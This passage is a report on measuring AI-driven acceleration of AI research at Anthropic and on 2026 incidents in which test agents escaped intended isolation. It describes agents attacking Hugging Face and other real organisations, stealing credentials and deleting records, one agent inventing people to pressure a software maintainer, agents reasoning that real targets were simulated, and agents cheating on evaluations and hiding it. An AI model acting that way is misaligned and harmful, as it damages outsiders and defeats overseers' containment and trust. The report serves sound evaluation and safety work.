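| 3 times | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 52 times | 3.2 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 6.7 | 20 |

If 30 per cent of the work stays slow, increasing the speed-up on the rest from 3 to 52 times, as on Anthropic's task, raises the overall speed-up from 1.9 to 3.2 times. After that, halving the slow share would raise the overall speed-up more than any further gain in coding speed could.

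The slow share can shrink if models take over some of the judging. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and found in a retrospective analysis that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. If an experiment takes almost none of their time, researchers can also try ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

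How far automated AI research can go depends on how much AI progress requires good judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models already do this well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress depends on open-ended research questions like those they tested. Computing power could also limit the speedup, since an agent that writes an experiment in a minute may still wait days for it to run.

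### Measuring real work

A staged test of the whole pathway would need an AI system to direct its own research for months and train a successor. That could cost as much as developing a model and would give only one result. If the AI system succeeded, it would have created the kind of system the test was meant to provide early warning of.

A company can avoid this by measuring its own work, since it carries out the whole pathway every time it builds a model. It can do so without simulations or proxy tasks, and the data cover thousands of tasks instead of two. Biology has no equivalent, because evaluators can't wait for people to build weapons and then measure how much a model helped.

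In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced such a measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by first sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

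The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own model did the rating.

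The index measures who does the work and is a poor measure of how fast the company is working. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of staff time and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, the company would be only 1.35 times faster. If the true gain is much larger, most of it must come from tasks that people still direct closely.

### The test of doubled pace

For release decisions, Anthropic uses a threshold based on speed. Its August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, sets the level of concern at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The speed-up must come from AI, so a company that only bought twice as many chips would not reach the threshold.

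In November, METR published an outside estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares it with the estimate in Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5. The assessments changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Assessment | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| July | Threshold not crossed; Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for research staff | Anthropic, self-reported |
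| August | Threshold not met, but Anthropic "less confident" than before | Anthropic, self-reported |
| September | No sustained doubling attributable to AI; speed-up of at least 1.5 times | Anthropic, self-reported |
| November | Pace roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times | METR, using Anthropic's internal data |

METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI.

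Under that attribution, AI alone accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so the pace is about 1.7 times the old one. Applying the same 80 per cent to the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so the pace could be above or below Anthropic's threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy.

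The comparison uses the earlier period as its baseline because there is no parallel Anthropic working without Claude to serve as a control group. METR cautions that growth may have been unusually slow in that period, which would make the later pace look too impressive. The index may also exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

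Staff surveys give much higher numbers. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In informal polls in October, some put their speed-up as high as 12 times. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower, and cites METR research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years, but the fixes did not necessarily bring the next model four years closer.

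METR's estimate is consistent with the rejected papers. According to Diario Popular, METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and that progress does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. A researcher who supplies the judgement can work much faster with an agent that would fail alone. An evaluator who tested only whether an agent could do research by itself would therefore have missed most of the acceleration. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

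### How far outsiders can check the figures

Company measurements can be criticized because nobody else can verify them. METR's May review shows why this matters. Anthropic had based part of its case on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

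The November assessment answers part of the objection. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to staff interviews, results from unreleased models, and information about training and computing power. The unreleased models mattered because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone who saw only the public ones could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

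Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it lists what it could and could not discuss, but readers have to trust its judgement on the rest. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

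Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as the automation index. That would help with verification at Anthropic but would not show what is happening at other developers.

### Detection after the fact

Even a perfectly verified measurement of pace comes late, because a change in a trend only becomes clear after several new models. If the pace doubles and evaluators need six months to be sure of it, the developer will have made as much progress in those six months as it used to make in a year. In November 2026, METR found an acceleration that it dates from October 2025, and Anthropic released several models in between.

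In its May review, METR asked Anthropic to report more evidence that could give earlier warning. Scores on coding tasks used to provide such evidence, but the best of those tests have saturated. By Amdahl's law, the next large gain would come from shrinking the slow share of the work, so evaluators should watch what models still do badly, such as deciding when an approach has failed and what to try next. Repeated shadow evaluations could track this, using a few thousand dollars and some days of expert time per paper, and Kirgis and colleagues plan more of them with newer models. If authors began to accept the agents' papers, the slow share would probably be about to shrink, and developers might learn of it before the pace of progress changed.

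## The 2026 test incidents: what realistic testing can cost

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had attacked real organisations. An evaluator choosing between a component test and an end-to-end test therefore also has to consider how the test could harm outsiders. The known harm came from isolated exercises, which are component tests, even though end-to-end tests look riskier because they usually run longer and imitate more of the real world.

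| Tester | Kind of test | Live internet access | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated exercises, each about one piece of software | Not intended | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Anthropic | Capture-the-flag exercises | Not intended | Agents broke into three organisations' systems; malicious software ran on 15 machines |
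| AISI | Two multi-step cyber ranges | Intended | None found |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got past both restrictions. While looking for answers to their exercises, they guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might have them. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

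The difficulty of the exercises was part of the cause, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the hidden string by cheating, but they kept going because they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

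OpenAI missed several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. In late May, an internal team saw agents breaking the rules by using the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

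OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. Their review covers only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it does not include the earlier warnings.

### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude attacked three organisations. Irregular had built the exercises. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

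Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target in its test. The model took credentials and user data, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

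In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its search had missed. It also revised its July explanation, which had mainly blamed the set-up because the models kept stating that the systems were simulated. It now concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real, and it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that correcting the prompt might not have been enough to prevent the attacks.

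### AISI's open ranges

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach real people without breaking out of anything. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these runs were among Mythos 5's 43, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

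In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain why agents broke the rules, because they also did so in runs with correct instructions.

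### Why component tests carry the risk too

A narrow component test can still give an agent a long time to cause trouble. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the whole Zero Energy network took 15.4 hours.

Testers also run many more component tests than end-to-end tests. If each run independently had a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an incident, a hundred runs of a cyber range would have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing at least one, and a hundred thousand short exercises would have a 99 per cent chance.

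About 1 in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first search attacked a real organisation, while 1 in 12 of AISI's runs took unsanctioned action. This does not show that ranges are more dangerous than single exercises, because AISI's agents had open internet access and a third of its runs used Mythos 5, the model most likely to attack outsiders in Anthropic's later experiments.

Evaluators switch off safeguards for both end-to-end and component tests. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testing with those protections on would be safer, but it could understate what an attacker could get from the model without them.

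### Open access or a sealed environment

AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. Letting the agent download tools and look things up makes the test fairer, and if the agent still fails, that is better evidence that the model lacks the ability. But if the agent misbehaves, only its restraint and the caution of people outside the test protect those it contacts.

Sealing the environment removes some of that danger but can make the test unrealistic, since agents may fail because they lack information any attacker could find. It can also accidentally make a task impossible. In May, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It kept looking for a solution and tried to get around the restriction. A sealed environment can also contain unplanned shortcuts, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy,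 that let agents succeed without showing every skill the designers wanted to test.

One compromise is to allow only the connections a task needs. OpenAI already had a version of this, with controlled access to software packages and no general internet access for many tasks, but it failed. The restrictions have to withstand the same hacking skills the test is meant to measure.

Cyber ranges often imitate real companies, so an agent can't treat a realistic target as proof that it has left the simulation. Anthropic thought in July that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope, but its later experiments give reason to doubt this. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The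 newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

### How cheating distorts a score

An agent can spoil a measurement without harming anyone. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended mainly on how it counted such runs:

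| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

For example, suppose an agent tries a long task 100 times. It succeeds honestly 30 times, fails honestly 30 times and cheats 40 times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success, so the task is beyond the agent's 50 per cent horizon under the first rule and within it under the second.

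Counting every cheating run as a failure can understate ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly. Counting these runs as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them can make the agent look too capable, because it may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks in its test set.

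METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

AISI found attempted cheating in every model it checked for it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports detected rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. These are minimum estimates, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

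These rates matter more for a range that an evaluator runs only ten times, because a single false success would raise the measured success rate by ten percentage points. If they applied there, between 56 and 78 per cent of sets of ten runs would contain at least one attempt to cheat. Asking the model is not a reliable check, because models did not consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

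For a threat assessment, some shortcuts should count as successes. An agent that exploits a misconfigured router has shown a relevant skill, because a real company may have one too. Finding the answer key to a hacking exercise does not show that the agent could do the exercise, and a real company would have no such key to find. Evaluators can record shortcuts separately and report the score with and without them.

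Even a disallowed shortcut can reveal a dangerous ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly stuck on exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, yet together they carried out a long attack on a real company. Their ExploitGym scores alone would not have revealed this ability. The incident doesn't provide a success rate, though, and because the agents had pooled their work, it can't show what one agent would do alone.

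### What changed, and what it costs

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, when it first found signs of unintended internet access. Reuters reported that by 31 August it had resumed external tests of unreleased models after a pause of several weeks, and that its pause on internal tests had been brief. It also suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes new rules for outside testers and the transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

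OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and paused some training of models intended for release. It also built more isolated test environments. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every test with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research.

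AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. It now requires a justification for internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber tests, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. It later used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra for the same type of unsanctioned attack, so that the behaviour could not harm outsiders.

These measures add to the cost of an end-to-end test, even if the model is cheap to run. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would produce about 185 hours of activity to monitor. Someone must also be available to respond to alerts and check the successes afterwards. Automated monitors can do part of this work, but Mythos 5's reasoning would have led one of Anthropic's new monitors to treat the model's attack as only a simulation.

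Component tests need these protections too, but an evaluator can reuse one secured environment for many similar exercises, while a new range may need its own network, connections and security review. Some precautions are also harder to apply to realistic tests. AISI is adding checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route, but a range like Zero Energy has no intended route to check. Its designers therefore have to build containment that holds even when an agent finds no permitted way to succeed and keeps trying.
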